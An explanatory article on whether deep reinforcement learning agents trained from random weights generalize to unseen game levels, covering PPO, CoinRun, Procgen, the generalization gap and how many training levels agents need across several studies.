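# How well reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch generalize to new game levels

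## Training from scratch and testing on unseen levels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Games suit it well because they provide images, accept button presses and keep score, so nobody has to label examples by hand. When a neural network picks the actions, the method is called deep reinforcement learning. By the mid-2010s, such agents could match human players on a large share of Atari 2600 games, but their scores did not show whether they had learned the game or just the particular levels they had played repeatedly. To find out, researchers train an agent on one set of levels, test it on levels it has never seen, and measure how far its score drops.

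Most of these experiments use *from-scratch* agents, also called *tabula rasa*. Their networks start from random weights and learn only from the game they train on.

### How a from-scratch agent learns

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of sixteen games with a typical set-up. At each time step, the network receives a 64 × 64 pixel colour image of the screen and outputs a probability for each of 15 actions. This function from image to action probabilities is the *policy*. The program samples an action from these probabilities, and the game advances one step and produces a new image and a reward, which is usually zero. An episode ends when the agent dies, finishes or runs out of time, and the total reward from the episode is its *return*.

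The network's initial weights are random, so they contain no information about what a wall or an enemy looks like, which button makes the character jump, or even that a patch of pixels moving together is one object. A person starting an unfamiliar platform game already has this knowledge. The network's only built-in advantage is that its convolutional layers apply the same small filters everywhere in the image, so what it learns about a pattern in one corner of the screen also applies in another.

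Two such networks recur in this research. *Nature-CNN*, the smaller one, has three convolutional layers and comes from DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent. *IMPALA-CNN*, which comes from the distributed training system described in *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), has 15 convolutional layers and about 1.6 million parameters. Its residual connections add the input of a group of layers to the group's output, which makes a deep network easier to train. Both networks output a policy and a *value function*, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation.

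The standard training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues' *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each round of training, the current policy plays several copies of the game in parallel, each for a fixed number of steps. For every action, PPO estimates an *advantage*, A, which is roughly how much more reward followed than the value function had predicted. It then adjusts the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely in the situations where they occurred, and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

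A single batch of play is noisy, and one large step based on it can wreck a policy that was working. So PPO removes the incentive for large steps. Write r for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximizes the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds r between the two bounds and ε is often 0.2. If an action had probability 0.50 and a positive advantage, raising it to 0.60 improves the objective and raising it further gains nothing. The clipping matters a good deal. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with it and −0.39 without it.

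Meanwhile, the algorithm adjusts the value function's predictions toward the rewards the agent received, and a small bonus for randomness can keep the policy from settling on one action too early. The agent then plays the next batch with the updated policy. A standard Procgen run repeats this cycle for 200 million time steps.

The training procedure uses only the training levels. It reinforces any behavior that earns reward on them, whether that behavior follows a general rule (jump when an obstacle is near) or depends on a coincidence (jump when this particular hill comes into view).

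### Levels, seeds and the generalization gap

A hand-made game has at most a few dozen levels, too few to study generalization properly. Procedural generation removes this limit by creating levels with an algorithm that makes random choices. For *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) wrote a generator that builds dungeons in the style of *The Legend of Zelda*. It lays out a maze, removes some of the walls at random, puts the player on an empty tile, and then places a key, an exit door and some enemies far from the player.

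A computer derives its "random" choices from a starting number, the *seed*, and the same seed gives the same choices every time. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the seed completely determines the level. A researcher can therefore train an agent only on the levels from, say, seeds 1 to 500, and test it on levels from other seeds. CoinRun has 2^32 seeds, about four billion, so a level drawn at random will almost never repeat one from training. If the agent's weights stay frozen during the test, it is a *zero-shot* test.

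The usual measure is the *generalization gap*:

gap = mean return on training levels − mean return on unseen levels

Suppose a coin is worth 10 points and an agent collects it in 95 of 100 episodes on its training levels but in only 60 of 100 on new ones. Its mean returns are 9.5 and 6.0, so its gap, the difference between them, is 3.5. An agent that presses buttons at random and reaches the coin in 5 of 100 episodes on either set has a gap of zero, even though it is useless. A small gap therefore doesn't show that an agent performs well. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make this point in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and recommend reporting the gap beside the return on unseen levels, never in place of it. It also helps to know the *random floor*, the return of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random on the same levels. An agent's gap can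 also vary with choices such as how long it was trained.

### Three kinds of test

"New" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion about these agents comes from running them together.

The mildest test uses new levels from the same generator as the training levels. The rules, artwork and typical difficulty stay the same, and only the arrangement is new. This test matches the usual machine learning assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, and the gap formula suits it best.

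A harder test changes a rule or the game's appearance, such as its colours or camera angle, or uses human-designed levels after training on generated ones. The training and test levels then come from different sources. This makes the gap between training and test scores harder to interpret, because the test levels may be easier or more difficult than the training levels.

The hardest test is a different game, where the picture means something else and the output that used to mean "jump" may now mean "fire". An agent trained from scratch has had no experience from which to learn the new rules, so zero-shot failure is almost certain. Results on new levels from the same generator are more informative, because the agent has already practised everything it needs for them.

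### Why Atari scores hid the problem

For years the main benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of several dozen Atari games. It was built to test whether one learning algorithm could master many games, with a fresh network for each, so it was reasonable to train and test on the same game. But this setup cannot distinguish skill from memorization. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that each game always began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same result, so an agent could in principle score highly by memorizing one good sequence of button presses.

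An algorithm called Brute did exactly that without looking at the screen, and in 2015 it beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games.

Researchers responded by adding noise. Some began each test episode with a random number of idle steps, or from the middle of a recorded human game. Machado and colleagues preferred *sticky actions*, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent just chose. Such noise makes Brute fail, but it has much less effect on a neural network that takes the screen as input, because the network can recognize its place in a familiar level and continue from there.

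In the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues later recreated the Atari situation by training agents on one fixed sequence of generated levels, where a new level appeared only once the agent had completed the one before. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

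### The studies of 2018

Three groups showed the problem within a few months of each other. The cleanest experiment is in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018). Its agents moved through small mazes that each held two objects worth +1, two worth −1, and a key worth 0.1 that ended the episode. The maximum score was therefore 2.1. Agents lost a point if they ran out of time, so an untrained agent could expect a negative score. Each maze had its own seed, and the test mazes were separate from the training mazes.

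The experiment also had a second version, in which a coin flip decided for every object in every training maze whether its reward changed sign. A bomb might be good in maze 17 and bad in maze 18. There is no rule to learn in such a world, so an agent that scores well on the training mazes must have memorized them. These are the results for the simplest maze, an open room, averaged over the three agents that did best in training:

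| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: unseen | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, every agent scores perfectly on the training mazes, but scores on unseen mazes range from very poor to perfect, so training scores alone cannot distinguish the agents. The random-reward columns show that the networks could memorize arbitrary rewards for a thousand mazes almost perfectly and began to struggle only at ten thousand. Yet the agents did learn a real pattern when one existed and the training set was large enough, so the capacity to memorize does not by itself mean that an agent will only memorize.

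Zhang and colleagues then tried the Atari remedies, random starting positions and sticky actions. Adding them to training raised scores on unseen mazes a little, but the agents could still fit randomized mazes almost perfectly. The remedies were less effective at detecting memorization. In the open-room mazes, agents that failed on new mazes kept their high scores on the old ones when tested with sticky actions, random starts or both.

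Recordings of individual agents suggest why adding randomness to a game can fail to reveal memorization. One agent had trained on just ten mazes with tunnel-like walls. In an unseen maze, it took the object next to it and then never left its corner. Sticky actions on a training maze barely affected it, since they only pushed it a square or so off its usual path. Starting it at a distant point in that same maze did reveal the problem, because it stayed stuck until time ran out. A second agent had trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards. It could find its way around a training maze from anywhere, so a random start did not reveal that everything it knew about which objects to collect was memorized. The study recommends keeping a separate set of test levels, even when the game is already noisy.

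Justesen and colleagues found the same failure in games closer to commercial ones. They used an algorithm related to PPO and the General Video Game AI framework, a library of over 160 simple arcade-style games. In the framework's Zelda game, an agent trained on a single human-designed level scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On three of the four other human-designed levels, it scored worse than an agent pressing buttons at random. On one of those three, it averaged −0.58, compared with 0.18 for random play.

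Training on four human-designed levels helped only slightly, while training on generated levels helped much more. After 100 million steps, an agent that met a new generated level in every episode scored 4.38, out of a maximum of 6.87, on unseen generated levels of the same difficulty. It scored lower on the five human-designed levels, between −0.29 and 2.49. The gap was wider in a version of Frogger, where the best agent won 57% of difficult generated levels but none of the human-designed ones. Its skill carried over to new levels from the same generator but not to levels from a different source.

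The third study, *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), criticized the field for tending to "train on the test set". It proposed a benchmark of 58 levels from three commercial *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, with 11 levels reserved for testing. The test levels mostly reuse objects and textures from the training levels in new layouts. An agent could practise on each test level for a million time steps, about 18 hours of game time, and its score was its average over that whole period, so the benchmark was not a zero-shot test.

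PPO starting from random weights on each test level averaged 1,489 points, where finishing a level is worth between 9,000 and 10,000. A short script that ignored the picture and replayed the button sequences that had scored highest averaged 1,904. PPO averaged 3,128 when it trained on all 47 training levels together before training on each test level, so some of what it learned transferred. Human players, who practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour, averaged 7,438.

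Nichol and colleagues also found that the zero-shot score barely rose after the first few million steps of joint training, though training continued for hundreds of millions. They could not tell whether a better method would have kept the score rising or whether 47 levels were too few to learn from, because there was no way to generate thousands more Sonic levels. CoinRun, a much simpler game that imitates Sonic, came with a level generator for this purpose, and its agents needed thousands of training levels to generalize to unseen ones.

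## How many levels CoinRun agents need

Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with different networks and on different numbers of levels. Agents with the better network needed about 4,000 training levels before they played new levels almost as well as the levels they had trained on.

### The game

In each CoinRun level, the character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right. Buzzsaws, chasms, and enemies that pace back and forth are between them, and touching any of these kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. An ideal player needs 50 to 500 steps, depending on the level. Because the coin is always at the end, an agent can succeed by running right and dodging obstacles without learning to recognize the coin.

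For each level, the generator first picks one of three difficulties with equal probability. The difficulty affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. A training set therefore mixes short, easy levels with long, hard ones.

The agent receives one still image at a time, which does not show whether a character in mid-air is rising or falling. The original CoinRun therefore paints two small squares in the top left corner of the screen. The shade of the first gives the horizontal speed, from black (full speed left) to white (full speed right), and the shade of the second gives the vertical speed in the same way. Cobbe and colleagues also tried showing the agent several recent frames, or giving the network a memory. The overall pattern was similar, but those agents generalized less well, so the published CoinRun scores come from the most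 favourable of the three set-ups.

CoinRun is simple by design. With enough levels and enough training, PPO learns to play nearly all of it well. So when an agent fails on new levels, it is not because the game is too hard for PPO.

### The experiment

For each network, eight agents trained on fixed sets of levels, which ranged in size from 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth agent trained on a newly generated level in every episode. All nine trained for 256 million time steps.

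When Cobbe and colleagues announced CoinRun in December 2018, they noted that an episode lasts about 100 steps on average and that the agent with unlimited levels played roughly 2 million of them. Every agent got the same total amount of practice, so one with 100 levels played each about 20,000 times, while one with 16,000 levels played each about 125 times.

After training, each agent played 10,000 episodes on levels from its training set and 10,000 on new levels, with its weights frozen. Cobbe and colleagues ran the experiment five times with new training sets each time, so the averages do not depend on a single draw of levels.

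### How the gap closes

The CoinRun paper exists in two versions that use different tests. The final version, from July 2019, tests agents on new levels of all three difficulties. That matches the mix in training, so subtracting one score from the other gives a proper generalization gap. These are its results at four points, as percentages of levels solved:

| Network | Training levels | Solved: training | Solved: unseen | Gap (points) |
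|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA-CNN | 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| IMPALA-CNN | 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| Nature-CNN | 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 |
| Nature-CNN | 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.6 |

Trained on 500 levels, the IMPALA-CNN agent failed on fewer than one in a hundred of those levels but on one in five new ones. Five hundred levels were not enough for it to generalize well, even though that is more than ten times the number in the Sonic benchmark's training set. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels for their experiments on regularization because this leaves plenty of room for improvement. With 4,000 levels, the gap between training and new levels almost disappeared.

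The number of training levels a CoinRun agent needs depends on its network. With 4,000 training levels, the smaller Nature-CNN still scored nearly 12 points lower on new levels than on training levels, and it needed about four times as many levels to bring that gap under 2 points. The IMPALA-CNN agent trained on 500 levels did slightly better on new levels than the Nature-CNN agent trained on 4,000.

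The table shows similarly small gaps for two agents, but the IMPALA-CNN agent solved 95.9% of new levels and the Nature-CNN agent only 87.6%. The Nature-CNN gap narrowed partly because the agent got worse on its training levels. It had solved 99.5% of them when there were only 100. If it had kept that score with 16,000 training levels, its gap would have been 11.9 points instead of 1.6.

A plausible explanation for this decline is that a small network can memorize 100 levels when it plays each one 20,000 times, but not 16,000 levels when it plays each one 125 times. With that many levels, it has to rely on general skill, and the Nature-CNN did not learn enough of it in 256 million steps. Even with unlimited levels, it solved only 90.9% of those it played in training, compared with 98.1% for the IMPALA-CNN.

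### The hardest levels

The first version of the paper, from December 2018, reports the same training scores but uses a tougher test, with new levels of the highest difficulty only. Its appendix gives results for every training-set size:

| Training levels | Nature-CNN: training | Nature-CNN: hard unseen | IMPALA-CNN: training | IMPALA-CNN: hard unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 30.5 | 99.4 | 30.4 |
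| 500 | 97.9 | 36.6 | 99.2 | 54.8 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 39.4 | 97.7 | 66.4 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 43.3 | 97.8 | 78.7 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 50.6 | 97.7 | 87.2 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 61.2 | 98.1 | 93.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 70.3 | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 95.5 |

The test levels are harder than the training levels as well as new, so the difference between training and test scores doesn't measure generalization alone. The unlimited agents in the bottom row meet a new level in every training episode, so their training scores already reflect performance on unfamiliar levels. The harder test levels therefore account for essentially all of the Nature-CNN agent's drop from 90.9% to 77.2%.

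It is fairer to compare each test score in the table with the one at the bottom of its column, which is for unlimited levels. With 4,000 levels, the IMPALA-CNN agent was still 8 points below that score on hard levels, although its gap across all difficulties was under 2 points. It took 8,000 levels to reduce the shortfall on hard levels to about 2 points. The Nature-CNN agent was still 7 points short with 16,000 levels. An average over all difficulties can hide that hard levels are the last to improve.

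The table also shows that the deeper network, the IMPALA-CNN, helped only when the training levels were varied enough. With 100 training levels, the two networks did equally badly on hard new levels. The IMPALA-CNN was 18 points ahead at 500 levels and 37 points ahead at 4,000. A still larger version, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels per layer, did even better on a fixed set of 500 levels. Beyond that size, the improvements became small and training became much slower.

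The code that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues released still draws its test levels only from the highest difficulty, so anyone who repeats the experiment by running it as documented should get scores closer to those in the second table than to those in the first.

A later experiment with the original game supports the general picture. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) designed a simpler network, with five convolutional layers and no residual connections, to find out what a CoinRun network detects in the image. They trained two agents at each of seven training-set sizes and tested them on levels of all difficulties. Every agent solved more than 99% of its training levels. On new levels, the average success rate rose from 63% with 100 training levels to 74% with 1,000, 90% with 3,000, 97.5% with 10,000 and 99.3% with 100,000, which left almost no gap between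 training and new levels.

Unlike the Nature-CNN, these agents kept their near-perfect training scores at every training set size, so their gap closed only because they got better at new levels. Five convolutional layers were enough for that, so depth alone does not explain the Nature-CNN's weakness. However, Hilton and colleagues also trained their agents differently. They used larger batches of play and trained their main agent for about 2 billion steps, roughly eight times as long as in the original experiment.

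### A maze game and a harder platform game

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other games to check that the result was not specific to CoinRun. Both games require memory, so the researchers extended the IMPALA-CNN with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a component that carries information from one time step to the next.

In *RandomMazes*, the agent must find the goal in a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide. It sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it, so in a large maze it has to remember where it has been. It moves one cell at a time and has 500 steps. The picture is simple, since every cell is a wall, an empty space, the goal or the agent.

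The maze game needed far more training levels than CoinRun. In the final version of the paper, the gap between success on training mazes and on new ones was still over 5 percentage points with 32,000 training mazes and did not close until there were 128,000. The first version tested agents only on mazes more than 20 cells wide, and the gap there was larger. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92.1% of them but only 37.0% of large new ones. With 32,000 training mazes, the scores were 98.6% and 79.5%, and with 128,000 they were 99.1% and 96.4%.

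How complicated a game looks does not by itself determine how many levels an agent needs. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the need for memory was part of the problem and questioned whether an LSTM is the right kind of memory, but they did not test another kind. Their announcement lists the relation between a game's complexity and the number of levels needed as a question for future research.

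*CoinRun-Platforms* uses the same characters and obstacles as CoinRun but scatters several coins across a larger level. The agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The game is much harder, so the agents trained for 2 billion steps. These are their average scores, over three runs:

| Training levels | Score: training | Score: unseen |
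|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

With 100 training levels, the agents collected most of the available reward on those levels and almost none on new ones. As the number of levels grew, training scores fell and test scores rose. At 1,600 levels, the gap between them was about 1.5 points, but the agents were mediocre on both sets.

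More surprisingly, the bottom half of the table shows that adding levels still helped after the gap had vanished at 25,600 levels. The score on new levels kept rising, from 12.2 to 15.9.

### Why training scores can rise again

As the number of training levels grows, training scores in CoinRun-Platforms fall from 14.0 to 10.4 and then climb to 16.0. When a network learns from labelled examples, its score on them usually drops as their number grows, because it has more to fit. The initial fall in CoinRun-Platforms follows this pattern, but the later rise does not.

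Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an *implicit curriculum*. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks ordered from easy to hard. Nobody orders the levels here, but the generator produces levels of varying difficulty, and an agent makes progress on the easy ones first. If the skills it learns there are general, they help on the harder ones.

If a level has a coin on a platform close to the start, an agent that presses buttons almost at random will sometimes collect it and receive a reward, and PPO will make those actions more likely. In a set of 100 levels, the agent can improve by learning a separate response to each level's scenery, but this doesn't help on a level where the first coin lies behind three monsters. In a very large set, the agent rarely meets the same level often enough to learn a separate response to it. Instead, it is rewarded repeatedly for responses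 that work on many levels, such as jumping when a monster approaches. These responses also take it further into difficult levels, to coins that random play would almost never reach.

On this account, a larger training set can raise the training score because practice on one training level improves play on another. In the middle of the range, at around 1,600 levels, agents have too many levels to memorize and too few to develop general skill fully.

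There is weaker evidence of the same effect in RandomMazes, where training scores rose from 92.1% on 1,000 mazes to 99.2% on 16,000. In the later Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues found rising training scores in many of the suite's other games too. They also trained agents on a single hand-picked difficult level in each of eight games, including CoinRun. Random play almost never earned a reward on these levels, and the agents had no easier levels to learn from. After 200 million steps, the average score was 0 in all eight games. The same algorithm makes good progress in these games when trained on a wide range of levels.

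This is good evidence that easy levels help agents learn hard ones, but it does not prove that the curriculum explains the whole rise. Neither paper tested this directly by keeping the number of levels fixed and changing the mix of easy and hard ones. The agents in CoinRun-Platforms had also not finished learning. With unlimited levels, scores levelled off at about 20 only after about 6 billion steps, three times as many as in the main experiment. Some of the rise in the table may therefore reflect faster learning, and agents with fewer levels might have partly caught up with more training.

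### Later versions and newer experiments

The CoinRun results above date from 2018 to 2020, and all but the test on one hand-picked level use the original game. The version in the Procgen suite has the same goal and similar obstacles, but it no longer shows the character's speed on the screen. Cobbe and colleagues call it "significantly more difficult" for that reason. Scores from the two versions cannot be compared, even though many papers call both CoinRun.

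In either version of CoinRun, an agent can score above zero without using what is on the screen. Keshari (2026) reports in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that an agent picking random actions averages 3.28 out of 10 on new levels at the easier of Procgen's two settings. A network trained with the screen blanked out gets about 5 out of 10, presumably because running right and jumping is often enough to reach the coin. The original CoinRun paper does not report a score for random actions, so it is unclear how much of the 63% that Hilton and colleagues measured with 100 training levels reflects any skill at reading the screen.

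The most recent experiment of this kind uses a better-known platform game. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained PPO agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 generated levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and tested them on 1,000 new ones. All agents earned reward for advancing through the level and for finishing it. The "runner" earned nothing else, the "killer" also earned reward for defeating enemies, and the "collector" for picking up coins and power-ups. An agent had ten attempts at each test level, and the level counted as won if any attempt succeeded. These are the percentages of new levels won:

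| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

A hundred training levels were again far too few, and agents did much better with thousands. The success rate for a single attempt would be lower than these figures, because an agent needed only one win in ten attempts to pass a level. The test also included only levels with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies. Arimura and colleagues give no training scores, so their results show how performance on new levels improves with more training levels, but not how large the generalization gap was.

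Between 10,000 and 50,000 levels, the runner hardly improved, the collector gained 10 points and the killer lost 14. Arimura and colleagues conclude that there is no single point at which adding levels stops helping. The collector also won far more levels than the runner, although the runner's reward depended more on winning. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on its reward as well as on its network and the game.

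Arimura and colleagues suggest an untested cause for the killer's decline. Every agent trained for the same total number of steps, so an agent with 50,000 levels practised each one a fifth as often as an agent with 10,000. Attacking enemies is riskier than running past them or collecting coins, and it may take more practice on each level to learn.

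## What the Procgen benchmark found across sixteen games

Agents needed very different numbers of training levels in CoinRun, RandomMazes and CoinRun-Platforms, so a result from one game does not reliably predict the result in another. Cobbe and colleagues used the Procgen suite to run the same experiment on sixteen games, with the same network and training settings.

### The games

All sixteen games use the image size and 15 actions described earlier, although a few of the actions do nothing in some games. A researcher can therefore train the same network design on any of them. The games otherwise have little in common. For each game, the table lists what the player does and gives two reference scores for easy mode, one that an agent can reach without seeing the screen and one that is roughly the best possible.

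| Game | What the player does | Blind score | Near-best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Runs right past obstacles to a coin | 5 | 10 |
| Ninja | Jumps across narrow ledges, avoiding bombs | 3.5 | 10 |
| Jumper | Searches an open platform world for a carrot | 3 | 10 |
| Climber | Climbs platforms and collects stars | 2 | 12.6 |
| Maze | Finds the cheese in a maze | 5 | 10 |
| Heist | Collects keys and opens locks to reach a gem | 3.5 | 10 |
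| CaveFlyer | Steers a ship through caves | 3.5 | 12 |
| Miner | Digs for diamonds under falling boulders | 1.5 | 13 |
| Chaser | Eats orbs in a maze, as in *Ms. Pac-Man* | 0.5 | 13 |
| Leaper | Crosses roads and rivers, as in *Frogger* | 3 | 10 |
| Dodgeball | Fights enemies with thrown balls | 1.5 | 19 |
| StarPilot | Flies and shoots in a side-scrolling sky | 2.5 | 64 |
| BossFight | Dodges and shoots one large enemy ship | 0.5 | 13 |
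| Plunder | Fires cannonballs at enemy ships only | 4.5 | 30 |
| FruitBot | Collects fruit and avoids other objects | −1.5 | 32.4 |
| BigFish | Eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones | 1 | 40 |

The seed determines each level's layout, artwork and background, as well as when and where enemies appear. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable, so unsolvable levels would not explain a high failure rate. Most of the games need little memory. In Maze, for example, the agent sees the whole maze, whereas in RandomMazes it saw only a small patch around itself.

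Each game has an easy and a hard mode. Hard mode is harder overall, but in either mode some levels are much harder than others.

### The standard protocols

Cobbe and colleagues defined two tests. The *sample-efficiency* test measures how quickly an agent learns when it trains on unlimited levels. In the *generalization* test, the agent trains on a fixed set of levels and then plays levels from the whole generator. Both tests produce a "Procgen score", but a score from the sample-efficiency test cannot show a generalization gap because that test has no separate set of training levels to compare with unseen ones.

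Procgen's recommended generalization test trains agents on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode. Each game takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor in hard mode and about 3 in easy mode. Running all sixteen games once therefore takes about 384 processor hours in hard mode and 48 in easy mode, which helps explain why most later papers use easy mode. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses it, training agents on seeds 0 to 199 of each game and testing them on seeds from 200 upward.

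### Putting the games on one scale

A coin in CoinRun is worth 10 points, while a good StarPilot agent can score more than 60. A plain average would mostly reflect the games with large scores. Cobbe and colleagues therefore convert each score to a *normalized return*:

normalized return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Here R is the agent's average return. Cobbe and colleagues found R_min, the "trivially achievable" score, by training a network with the screen blanked out. R_max is close to the best possible score. For eleven games, they worked it out from the rules. For CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, they generated many levels and averaged the maximum reward available in each. StarPilot and FruitBot have no obvious practical maximum, so they used the score of a PPO agent after 8 billion steps, 40 times the standard amount of training.

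Take the earlier example of a CoinRun agent that averages 9.5 points on its training levels and 6.0 on new ones. CoinRun's constants are 5 and 10 in both modes, so:

- training levels: (9.5 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.9
- unseen levels: (6.0 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.2

The raw gap of 3.5 points becomes a normalized gap of 0.7, which is very large. In easy-mode StarPilot, where the normalization constants are 2.5 and 64, the same 3.5 points would be a normalized gap of less than 0.06.

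The scale also shows that a CoinRun score of 6.0 is low. An agent with that score reaches the coin in 60% of new levels, but a network that cannot see the game reaches it in about half. Random play can score below zero on this scale. The random agent that Keshari measured at 3.28 points in CoinRun would have a normalized return of −0.34.

### From 100 to 100,000 levels

For each game, Cobbe and colleagues built training sets of 100 to 100,000 hard-mode levels. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on each set, repeated every run four times, and tested the agents on levels they had not played. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to the small sets. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

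OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), which the same team published when it released the suite, gave a lower figure. It reported that every game required 500 to 1,000 levels before agents could generalize to new ones. Agents begin to do noticeably better on new levels at around that number, but they need up to 10,000 to do as well on new levels as on the ones they trained on. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels for the standard hard-mode test because it is near the point where performance on new levels begins to improve.

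The Procgen paper shows the results as a graph for each game and does not list how many training levels each one needs. For its main experiments at 500 levels, *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (2020) selected six games with large gaps between performance on training levels and unseen levels: CaveFlyer, Climber, Dodgeball, FruitBot, Jumper and StarPilot. These include platform games, shooters and a game about collecting fruit, so genre alone does not predict where agents will overfit. *Action-driven contrastive representation for reinforcement learning* tested BigFish and Plunder after training on 200 levels, and BigFish stood out for its clear drop in performance on unseen levels.

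Cobbe and colleagues found that in some games the gap at 500 training levels was small only because the agents played badly on both the training levels and the new ones.

An agent can do badly even on levels it has played thousands of times, because a small training set may contain too few easy levels to learn from. This *implicit curriculum* effect was seen in CoinRun-Platforms. In such a game, adding levels may at first widen the gap between training and test scores, or raise both scores together. Ranking games by this gap would therefore mix games where agents generalize easily with games they have hardly learned to play.

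### One fixed sequence of levels

In the main experiment, each episode begins on a random level from the training set. In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues put each game's levels in a fixed order to imitate Atari.

Every episode began on level 1. Each time the agent completed a level, it moved on to the next, and the episode ended when it failed. The sequence had no last level, but agents rarely got beyond level 20 in any game, even in easy mode. Because every episode started again from level 1, agents practised the early levels far more than the later ones.

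In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels, but their scores fell sharply when the test put the levels in a random order. Although the rules and controls stayed the same, an agent that had learned to clear level 1 and move on to level 2 could now start an episode on an unfamiliar level.

The agents may have generalized poorly because they saw so few levels, rather than because the order was fixed. An agent that never gets past level 20 has trained on at most 20 levels, and agents in the main experiment already overfitted badly with 100. The experiment did not separate these two effects, but Atari games combine them in the same way, so the combined effect is what matters for judging Atari scores.

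The same version of PPO, with settings tuned for Procgen, also achieved competitive scores on Atari. So an algorithm can do well on Atari and still produce agents that fail on new levels when trained on a small, fixed set of levels. This does not prove that any particular Atari agent has memorized its game. The original games have no level generator, so nobody can run the equivalent test on them directly.

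### Wider networks

On CoinRun, the IMPALA-CNN did much better than the smaller Nature-CNN. Cobbe and colleagues tested whether that held across the sixteen games, and whether making the IMPALA-CNN wider would help further. A wider network has more filters in its convolutional layers, and each filter produces one *channel*, a map of where its pattern appears in the image. The researchers trained the IMPALA-CNN with its normal number of channels, twice as many and four times as many, and reduced the learning rate for the wider versions.

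On average, each increase in network width sped up learning on unlimited levels and raised the score on unseen levels after training on 500. The gains were much larger in some games than in others. The Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train.

Later work complicates the idea that size caused the improvement. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, examined how the IMPALA-CNN's weights are distributed across its layers. At normal width and with Procgen's small images, the network has about 626,000 weights, and 84% of them are in a single layer, which takes in every cell of every channel's map and outputs 256 numbers. They discovered this layer's odd role by accident, when a programming mistake removed most of its weights and the agent still played well.

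*Global average pooling* replaces the cell-by-cell input with the average of each channel's map. The network still receives information about how strongly a pattern appears, but much less about where. At double width, this cuts the number of weights from 1.44 million to 409,000. Trained with PPO on 200 easy levels, the largest version tested scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the IMPALA-CNN, with 35% fewer weights.

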